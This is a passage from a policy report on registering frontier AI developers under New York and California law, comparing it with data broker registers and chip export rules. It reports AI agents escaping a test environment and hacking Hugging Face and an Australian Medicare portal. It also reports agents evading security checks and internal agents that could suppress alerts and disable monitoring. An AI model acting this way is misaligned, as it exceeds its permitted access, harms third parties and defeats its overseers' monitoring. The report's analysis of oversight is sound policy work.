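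A law could cover both versions of Orrin by requiring any developer to register if it passes either 10^26 operations or $1 billion in spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combined tests and think they could be a sensible intermediate step. Tessel would then have to register if it spent enough on research. Pike and Lantern would still not have to register, and a limit low enough to include them would also cover a great many harmless companies and hobbyists.

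## What stays hidden after a developer has registered?

Better thresholds would bring more developers onto a register, but officials learn little about what a company is doing with its models from knowing who it is. OpenAI was one of the best-known AI companies in the world in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

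### One model from training to release

Suppose Calder has registered in New York and has staff there and in California. It trains its model from 7 January to 30 June 2027, uses it internally from 1 July, and sells access from January 2028. The table shows how the two states' laws apply to the model at each stage, based on the texts from the New York State Senate and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

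| Stage | What Calder must publish | What it must send officials in confidence | What it need not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A safety framework covering its frontier models | Nothing about the run | The run's existence, size and location |
| Internal use | Nothing new | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | What staff use the model for, unless a summary covers it |
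| Release | A transparency report | Further summaries while internal use continues | The computing and data used in training, and when internal use began |
| After a critical safety incident | Nothing | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | Technical records of what the model did |

The safety framework can cover all of Calder's models, so a reader might not learn that a new one is in training. A model can cause problems even during training. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September 2026 and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours, according to the state's complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

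Calder has 30 days after each quarter to send New York its summary, so the first could arrive on 30 October, four months after its staff started using the model. Delaney writes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. Some models will therefore be on sale before the confidential summary is due, and their public reports could appear before then too.

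Calder also only has to summarise the assessments it makes. Neither law specifies which tests to run or how often, and Calder largely decides both in its own framework. If the framework requires an assessment only when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, and Calder's staff conclude that this model has not, Calder may have nothing to send. The summaries cover only catastrophic risks, so they can also omit smaller dangers.

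When Calder releases the model, its transparency report must also describe the role of outside evaluators. Calder could have given them access to the model months earlier without publishing anything, because access for testing does not count as deployment.

### Redactions and the developer's own judgement

Calder may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires it to send the full text to officials. New York's office may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks, and officials could then compare the full text with the published version. Without that requirement, officials would need a reason to ask for the full text, and the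 information that would give them one might be in the redacted passages.

Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Both also require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that commits to less has fewer commitments it can violate. New York's wording gives officials slightly more to enforce, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while in California it need only describe how the developer "approaches" it.

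The frameworks companies wrote before these laws took effect were mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against established risk management practice. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54 per cent. The study graded written commitments, so the scores don't show how careful a company was or whether it followed its own framework.

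### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence on 20 July, and it made an announcement the day after.

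Most of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI had not released, according to Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that it had never intended to release this model. A transparency report on it would therefore never have been due. European incident duties are also of doubtful help because they apply only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

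Registering OpenAI would have changed almost nothing. New York's register did not exist yet, but officials already knew of OpenAI, and a list of developers would not have helped Hugging Face work out which one was attacking it. A summary of internal risks was the only filing that might have alerted officials beforehand. California already required these summaries but exempts them from its public records law, so the public cannot find out whether the state received one that covered this model.

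OpenAI concluded that it could have prevented the breach by acting on earlier signals. An auditor could have found that weakness by testing whether alerts reached someone able to stop a run. But the activity that led up to the attack began only in May, so a yearly audit in March would have come too early to catch it.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI took much longer to notice the intrusion, and then another month to tell the government. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament.

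According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. The company said it had found no evidence that its models accessed patient records.

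The next table counts the two states' deadlines from the day OpenAI found each incident, as if New York's law had been in force and both incidents had qualified.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 8–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI finds evidence | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI discloses it | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to Services Australia |
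| New York's 72 hours end | 23 July | 15 August |
| California's 15 days end | 4 August | 27 August |

A reporting deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face announcement. In the Medicare case, New York's deadline could have produced a report 26 days before OpenAI's email, but no deadline could have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice. The report would also have gone to officials in Manhattan instead of Canberra, and neither state's frontier AI law requires a developer to tell the victim.

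Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises OpenAI's statement. The company said it had meant to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Waiting to finish an investigation would be risky under New York's law, and the National Law Review warns developers not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

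However, the Medicare intrusion probably would not have qualified as a critical safety incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The case for reporting the Hugging Face attack is stronger. Investigators found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which might count as deceiving their developer. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's legislators chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

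Australian officials easily identified OpenAI once they read the email, but OpenAI either had no direct line to the officials responsible or didn't use one. New York's register gives officials three contacts at each developer, but a developer also needs to know whom to call when its model has hacked a government. An AI regulator could pass on such warnings if its staff checked its inbox more than once a day.

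### Incidents the public had not heard of

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the incidents. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that every major AI laboratory has faced it (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

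The state learned much of this by investigating. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He is reportedly suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, not for breach of SB 53. A company could have dozens of incidents like these without having to report any of them to California.

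OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants SB 53 amended to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. If that monitoring fails, a developer may honestly report that nothing happened. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

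### How much known developers disclose

Large developers would be visible without a register, but they disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how their models are built, the models themselves and how they are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average for the 13 companies as 41, four points higher than in 2023.

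Scores fell partly because the researchers revised the indicators for the first time, raised the standard for several of them, and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and attributes such differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

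Companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing they used for training. This is a problem in New York and California, where the amount of computing determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer. Neither state makes developers publish the figure, so outsiders who suspect that a company has miscounted usually have only estimates to rely on.

The index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has made companies more open. The state's reports may not show this either. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Neither has to grade each company's framework. Anyone can check whether a framework exists and covers the ten subjects the law lists, but not whether its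 redactions were necessary or whether staff follow it.

### Auditors and evaluators on the premises

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. They say California needs to strengthen the checking by building up independent assessment and making sure officials hear enough about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

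After the Hugging Face attack, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not see the pact as a substitute for legislation.

A resident evaluator would work inside the company all year, with access to unreleased models and records of what they do, whereas an auditor visits at intervals. OpenAI allowed similar access on a small scale in response to the July attack. Two people from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR stated publicly that, apart from what it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing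 important to METR's conclusions.

The visit produced information that OpenAI had left out of its own account. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the two reports, criticizes OpenAI's for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's does quote it. But OpenAI had invited the investigators, and they arrived after the damage. Evaluators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to avoid offending it. A law could protect them by guaranteeing access and letting them report to the regulator without the company's approval. Even then, three people could not read billions of runs, so they would have to test the company's monitoring and examine a sample of runs themselves.

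Resident evaluators would have been most useful in the Medicare case. OpenAI searched its old runs only after the Hugging Face attack, but an evaluator with the same records could have searched them in June. An evaluator with a duty to report could have told a regulator in August, once OpenAI had recorded the incident.

### The case for confidentiality

Publishing everything would also do harm by exposing trade secrets or showing hackers which weakness to attack. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions. Staff needed time to confirm and repair the flaw, and they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

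Companies may also be less candid if their reports become public or are used in court. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against it, and lawyers for other companies may now advise their clients to count incidents more narrowly. A regulator could reduce this fear by promising not to penalise prompt and honest reports, though it would need to keep its power to punish the conduct they reveal.

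Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked and what the agents did. His company recovered about 17,600 actions from the July attack. Traces would let outside researchers check a developer's story, but they could also contain passwords and working attack methods. A company could give the full traces to officials immediately and publish an edited version after the repairs.

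These reasons justify hiding an incident's details, often only for a time, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding that it happened. Publishing only anonymous yearly totals hides more than necessary. If ten developers reported 100 incidents and one of them accounted for 80, readers couldn't tell from the total. Officials could instead publish each developer's count and add a sentence on each incident once the victim had fixed the flaw.

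Governments can also share reports with each other while keeping them from the public. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Delaney proposes that developers use one standard for reporting internal risks to New York, California and the EU, which would make it easier for officials to notice if a company told them different things.

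## What happens to developers who do not register, and how can they be found?

After the break-ins of 2026, officials at least knew which company to question. If a company never registers, they have no contact there and receive no reports from it. A company saves money by registering when doing so costs less than the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance that officials discover the omission) plus any other losses from being unregistered, such as lost customers.

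### The price of not filing in New York

New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or 0.073 per cent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Under section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, the office may also charge a non-filer "an amount equal to the assessments owed", so a company that officials find may still have to pay its share of the office's costs.

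Suppose again that this share is $1 million a year. A company that files pays $1 million, and one that officials find after a year pays $1.365 million. A company that cares about nothing but these payments should file only if it puts the chance of discovery above 73 per cent.

It is unclear whether the Attorney General's larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to a missing disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) allows them when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires. Filing a statement with the office is arguably a way of transmitting it, and the penalty in section 1428 is in addition to any others in the Act. But section 1428 refers to filing, while the Act uses "transmit" for the summaries of internal risk. The National Law Review calls the two sets of penalties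 distinct. The law takes effect only in January 2027, so no court has considered the question.

The answer may matter little for a company that is hiding, because it will probably break other duties too. Publishing a safety framework, for example, would reveal that it considers itself a large developer. The table compares filing for a year with not filing. The last row assumes that the safety duties cost $3 million a year, and that a court imposes the maximum penalty for one missing framework and four withheld summaries.

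| What the company takes into account | Cost of filing | Bill if officials find it after a year | Chance of discovery above which filing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty and share of the office's costs | $1 million | $1.365 million | 73% |
| The same, plus the Attorney General's maximum for the missing statement | $1 million | $2.365 million | 42% |
| Daily penalty, share of costs and the safety duties | $4 million | $14.365 million | 28% |

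One advantage of a small daily penalty is that it gives a company little reason to keep quiet about an honest mistake. A company that finds it miscounted its operations and files 90 days late owes at most $90,000 in daily penalties. The threat of the larger penalties weakens this advantage, unless the company published its framework on time.

Once discovered, the company can file its statement and keep operating, since no official can reject the statement. If it still refuses to file, the Attorney General might use a general New York law that lets her ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. An order to stop using a model would cost most developers far more than $1,000 a day.

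### Why the famous companies will probably file

If a company like OpenAI failed to register, the chance of discovery would be close to 100 per cent, and filing is cheaper in every row of the table. The company would also lose more than the fine. Banks and government departments often make suppliers promise that they obey the law, investors ask about legal risks, and a journalist would notice the missing name within days.

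A trading firm with $600 million in revenue might train a frontier model for its own analysts in Manhattan. Because it doesn't sell the model, it has no customers to lose. If it estimates a 5 per cent chance of discovery, not filing for a year has an expected cost of about $68,000 under the terms in the first row and $718,000 under those in the last. Filing would cost $1 million and $4 million respectively. Many firms would file anyway because it is legally required. But a first list that included every well-known developer would not be evidence that this firm had filed, because well-known developers have different incentives.

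If registering costs $1 million and an unregistered developer has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to reach $20 million before registering made financial sense. At a 50 per cent chance, $2 million would be enough. With better detection, regulators can therefore deter developers with a smaller fine, which a court is less likely to strike down as excessive.

### Developers without a company

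Most informal developers are exempt from New York's register because they have little or no revenue. If one did have to file, someone would first have to decide who should do it. Lantern, the group of volunteers who modify an open model, may have no owners, no main place of business and nobody with authority to file. A regulator would probably look for whoever organises the work, holds the money or controls the website, but that person could reply that the others never gave them any authority.

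An anonymous publisher is harder to deal with. One person can take a model with open weights, undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and upload the result under an invented name. The hosting site has the uploader's account, email address and IP address. A court could order the site to hand these over, but they may not lead to a real name. Even if they did, the publisher probably would not have broken any registration rule in New York, because the modification would have used only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

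It can be unclear who has jurisdiction over a project spread across several countries. Suppose forty volunteers in twelve countries lend a project fifty chips each, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Even without the delays of working over the internet, the project would take almost four years to reach 10^26 operations, so it is unlikely to train a frontier model. It could reach 10^24 in about two weeks. If the law applied to the project at all, officials in New York could fine a member who lived there, but the other members could carry on.

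Once weights are public, no order can bring them back. A hosting site can remove its copy, which stops casual users but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Officials can still act against businesses that sell access to the model and people who commit crimes with it. They have a better opportunity to act before the original developer releases the weights, because that developer is probably a company with an address and can test how easily others could remove the model's safeguards.

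### What a cloud company can see

Developers who rent their chips leave records with a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could also check customers' claims about their work and, in some cases, enforce the rules by cutting off a customer.

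A cloud company bills by the number of chips and hours, so it can calculate the most operations a customer could have performed. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, a customer would need about 16,000 chips for half a year to reach 10^26 operations. Very few customers rent that much. The company could ask each of them for a registration number or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one, much as app stores in China check filings. New York's law does not require cloud companies to do this.

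The records show less about what the chips are doing. A customer with 16,000 chips may be training one large model, training several small ones or running a finished model for millions of users. Patterns of activity can help a cloud company tell these apart, but it cannot be certain without reading its customers' code. It also sees only its own part of a project that uses several providers, and nothing of a developer that owns its chips.

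In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind the rule's AI reporting duty in January 2025. The rule would have been little use to New York's register because it did not require checks on American customers.

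### Megaspeed and its customers

Sales records can help officials find developers who buy chips instead of renting them. But the buyer may rent the chips to someone else, as Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, illustrates. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be 115,000 chips, more than twice as many as Calder's. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business and the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

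American law restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. According to a joint statement by Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026), summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

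The government waited another 17 months, until 23 November 2026, to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies could pass advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law.

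The buyer was highly visible to officials, who had the seller's records, help from local authorities and a chance to walk around the site. Yet more than two years after the inquiry began, they had not publicly established who used the computing power, or what for. Inspectors can count the chips on a visit, but they can't tell by looking who is renting them. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, a letter that month from Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If those reports are right, officials could have learned little from the data centres' names about who was developing AI there.

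Sales records also miss chips that smugglers divert after the first sale. According to the joint statement, 17 defendants in six other investigations have been charged over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since said it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. That would help find a missing chip but would not identify the customer using it.

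### The American rule of November 2026

A week before the blacklisting, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export control rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule took effect on 19 November.

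"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. About 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, about 130 times lower than the limit for computing clusters in President Biden's 2023 order. A cluster of that size would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit applies even to customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

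The rule requires a chip supplier to obtain information about how a data centre buying its chips checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

Several provisions deal with arrangements that would otherwise hide the end user:

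- The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing a customer's work among linked sites.
- Access through an intermediary counts. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes a customer that trains models on behalf of a restricted company.
- A data centre that takes on a restricted customer after it has received its chips needs a licence at that point, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
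- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the type and number of chips shipped, the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users. Federal officials will therefore have an ongoing record of which American companies have chips in those five countries.

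The rule does not create a similar record of chips inside the United States, which would be more useful to New York. A chip in a Texas data centre has never left the country, so no export rule applies to it. The checks concern a customer's nationality, and a supplier does not have to find out how many operations a customer has performed or whether the customer has registered with a state. Suppliers and data centres will keep most of the information in their own files. Federal officials can ask for it, but the rule gives state officials no right to see it.

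The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to say the export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. It now says some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. The agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress could settle the matter in the year-end defence bill, and one proposal for that bill would ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips outright.

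### Electricity, published models and insiders

A large data centre is hard to hide from its electricity supplier. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, Calder's fifty thousand chips need about 70 megawatts, enough for a small city. Building permits and satellite images can reveal a site of that size before it opens. But the 758 chips in the November rule would draw only about one megawatt, which would not stand out among ordinary business customers. In May 2025 the export control agency told suppliers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 7,000 chips.

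Electricity use doesn't show who rents the chips or whether the chips are training a model or running one, but it is more useful alongside other records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official with both figures could notice a site using far more power than its declared chips needed and ask what else was running there.

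Sites that host models can help officials find developers who publish their weights. Anyone can count the weights in a published file, but the number of training operations also depends on how much data the developer used, which the file does not show. A model with as many weights as Calder's but a tenth of the training data would be well below New York's threshold. Officials would have to ask the developer, or estimate from test scores.

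Research papers, job advertisements and leaderboards can also draw attention to a laboratory that nobody knew was working at this scale. They are most useful for finding developers who want customers, staff or prestige. A company that wants none of these from its model, such as the trading firm, has no reason to publish anything.

An unregistered developer's employees may be the best source of information about it. An engineer can know how many operations were used to train the model, what the model is for and whether managers decided not to register, and no outside record contains all of that. A small group of friends is less likely to include an informant, because everyone may agree with the project.

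New York has not made it easy to report a missing registration. The public reporting form that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* describes is only for critical safety incidents, so someone who knows only that a company trained a very large model and never registered has no incident to report. The Attorney General's whistleblower portal is a better place for that information, and the office could add a box for unregistered developers to its own form.

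Rewards might bring more people forward, but New York's fine is too small to fund adequate ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. If New York paid 30 per cent, a year of daily penalties would produce a reward of about $110,000, which a senior AI engineer can earn in a few months. Few people would risk their career for that, especially when the law does not protect them from dismissal.

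### Privacy and cost

Identity checks on every cloud customer would collect personal information about millions of people who rent a few chips to run a website or finish a university project. Checking only customers above a high limit avoids most of this. At the price used earlier, $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 16,000 chips for half a year would pay about $140 million. A background check costing $50,000 would add less than 0.04 per cent to that bill. Nearly all the customers checked would be companies, which have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals.

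The burden of checking customers grows as the chip limit falls. To catch runs of 10^25 operations, a cloud company would have to check customers with about 1,600 chips, many of whom do ordinary scientific or commercial work. At 758 chips, suppliers and data centres abroad now have to trace the owners of a much larger group. Because the law presumes the worst when a customer's ownership is unclear, some data centres will probably turn away lawful customers whose owners are hard to trace, as banks sometimes do under money-laundering rules.

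Developers also have reason to worry about what cloud companies record, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out chips and also build or sell AI models. A record of how many chips a rival uses, and when, could reveal that the rival is about to release a new model. A cloud company needs those figures to bill customers, but its own model developers do not need to see them. A law that made cloud companies check their customers could require them to keep the records separate from their AI business and limit reports to the customer's identity and total computing.

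## How complete are registers in other fields, and what brings people onto them?

Nobody yet knows how complete New York's register of AI developers will be. But American governments have registered other trades for years, and researchers have tried to count the people and companies who stayed off those registers. Economists have also run experiments in which they offered some unregistered businesses help or money and had inspectors visit others.

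### Estimating how many names are missing

Officials have no full list of those who ought to register, so they can estimate how complete a register is only by comparing it with a list made for another purpose, such as a trade directory or another state's register.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, putting them back, and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose a register lists 200 firms and a trade directory lists 150, with 100 firms on both. The register then includes two thirds of the directory's firms. If it also includes two thirds of all firms in the trade, the trade has 300 firms (200 × 150 ÷ 100). The two lists together contain 250 different firms, so about 50 are on neither.

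This works only if being on one list doesn't change a firm's chance of being on the other. In practice, a firm with a compliance department tends to be on both, and a firm that is hiding avoids both. Suppose another 100 firms keep off every list. The two lists and the estimate of 300 would not change, but the true total would be 400, so the register would be half complete instead of two-thirds complete. Adding a third list would not help if the same firms avoided that one too.

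Bad matching has the opposite effect. If a clerk misses 20 of the 100 shared names, perhaps because some firms used a trading name on one list and a legal name on the other, the estimate rises to 375. De Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013), in *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, had this problem in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. Their surveyors listed more than 10,000 businesses and removed those that appeared in both a city and a state database. When interviewers later tried to survey 5,419 of the remaining businesses, they found that 1,455 had papers proving they were registered and 832 had closed for good. About 42 per cent of these apparently unregistered businesses were therefore either registered or closed.

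The method is also unreliable for very short lists. If New York had nine AI developers on its register, California had reports from eight, and seven appeared on both lists, the estimate would be about ten developers. If six appeared on both, the estimate would be twelve, and one subsidiary filing under an unfamiliar name could cause that difference. With so few names, officials would do better to call each company.

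### Data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Registered Data Brokers in the United States* (2021) reports that researchers at a consumer group had identified 180 possible brokers in 2018, before any state required them to register. A year later Vermont's register listed 238, and by July 2021 the registers of Vermont and California together listed 540. Some of these may have been new businesses, but the registers clearly revealed many companies that outsiders had missed.

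In 2025 the same group worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, to compare five registers in four states, and found 750 different brokers. The table uses figures from a letter to California's regulators by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) and from its published analysis. It leaves out an older Californian register.

| State register, April 2025 | Brokers on it | Brokers found only on other registers |
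|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 |
| Vermont, including expired entries | 441 | 309 |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 |
| Texas | 226 | 524 |

California's register was 61 per cent complete if all 750 brokers had to register there, but some did not. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* points out that a broker in Texas that sells only Texans' data does not have to register in California, and that a broker on Vermont's list in 2020 may since have left the business. Some of the missing brokers may only have been late, as California's register had grown to 522 entries by the time the analysis appeared. On the other hand, the total of 750 omits any broker that ignored every state's law, the kind a regulator would most like to find.

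The two-list method would probably have given too low a total here. In 2021 the registers of California and Vermont had 792 entries from 540 businesses. If each repeated entry was a business on both registers, 252 were on both, and the method gives at most about 620 brokers, well below the 750 that researchers found four years later. New brokers and new registers explain part of the difference, but a broker that obeys one state's law is also likely to obey another's, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

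In California, data brokers must register every year by 31 January or face a fine of $200 a day, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the state is raising the annual fee from $6,000 to $9,500. A full year's fine is $73,000, nearly eight times the new fee. Registered brokers also lose some of the data they sell, because since January 2026 Californians have been able to use a free state website to ask all of them at once to delete their personal data. An unregistered broker avoids both the fee and these requests until officials find it.

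California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, formed a "strike force" in November 2025 to investigate data brokers. By August 2026 it had penalised fourteen of them for failing to register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins*. The fines are modest. Captain Compliance's *CalPrivacy Fines SalesIntel $36,400 as California’s Data Broker Enforcement Blitz Accelerates* lists three from August and September, of $116,490, $52,400 and $36,400, the largest including a $6,000 fee. The orders can matter more than the fines. CalPrivacy (2026) also made SalesIntel, a broker in Virginia, connect to the deletion website and process future deletion requests. Another broker, Datamasters, had to declare that it does not buy or sell Californians' data, which in effect shut it out of the state.

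S&P Global, one of the world's largest financial data companies, was also missing from the register. It had meant to register in January 2025 and believed it had, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*. Its absence from the public list went uncorrected for 313 days, until the agency contacted it, and it paid $62,600. Even a large company with plenty of lawyers can therefore fail to register by accident. A gap in a list of ten AI developers would be easier to spot than one in a list of 500 brokers.

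A register can list every company it should and still contain errors. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) warns brokers that they owe a fine for each day that incorrect information about them appears, and says the agency has already brought several cases over such errors. Connecticut and New Jersey have now created registers too, bringing the number of states with one to six, according to DataGrail's *The 2026 Field Guide to Data Broker Compliance* (2026). Other states can compare their own lists with each new register.

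### Lobbyists

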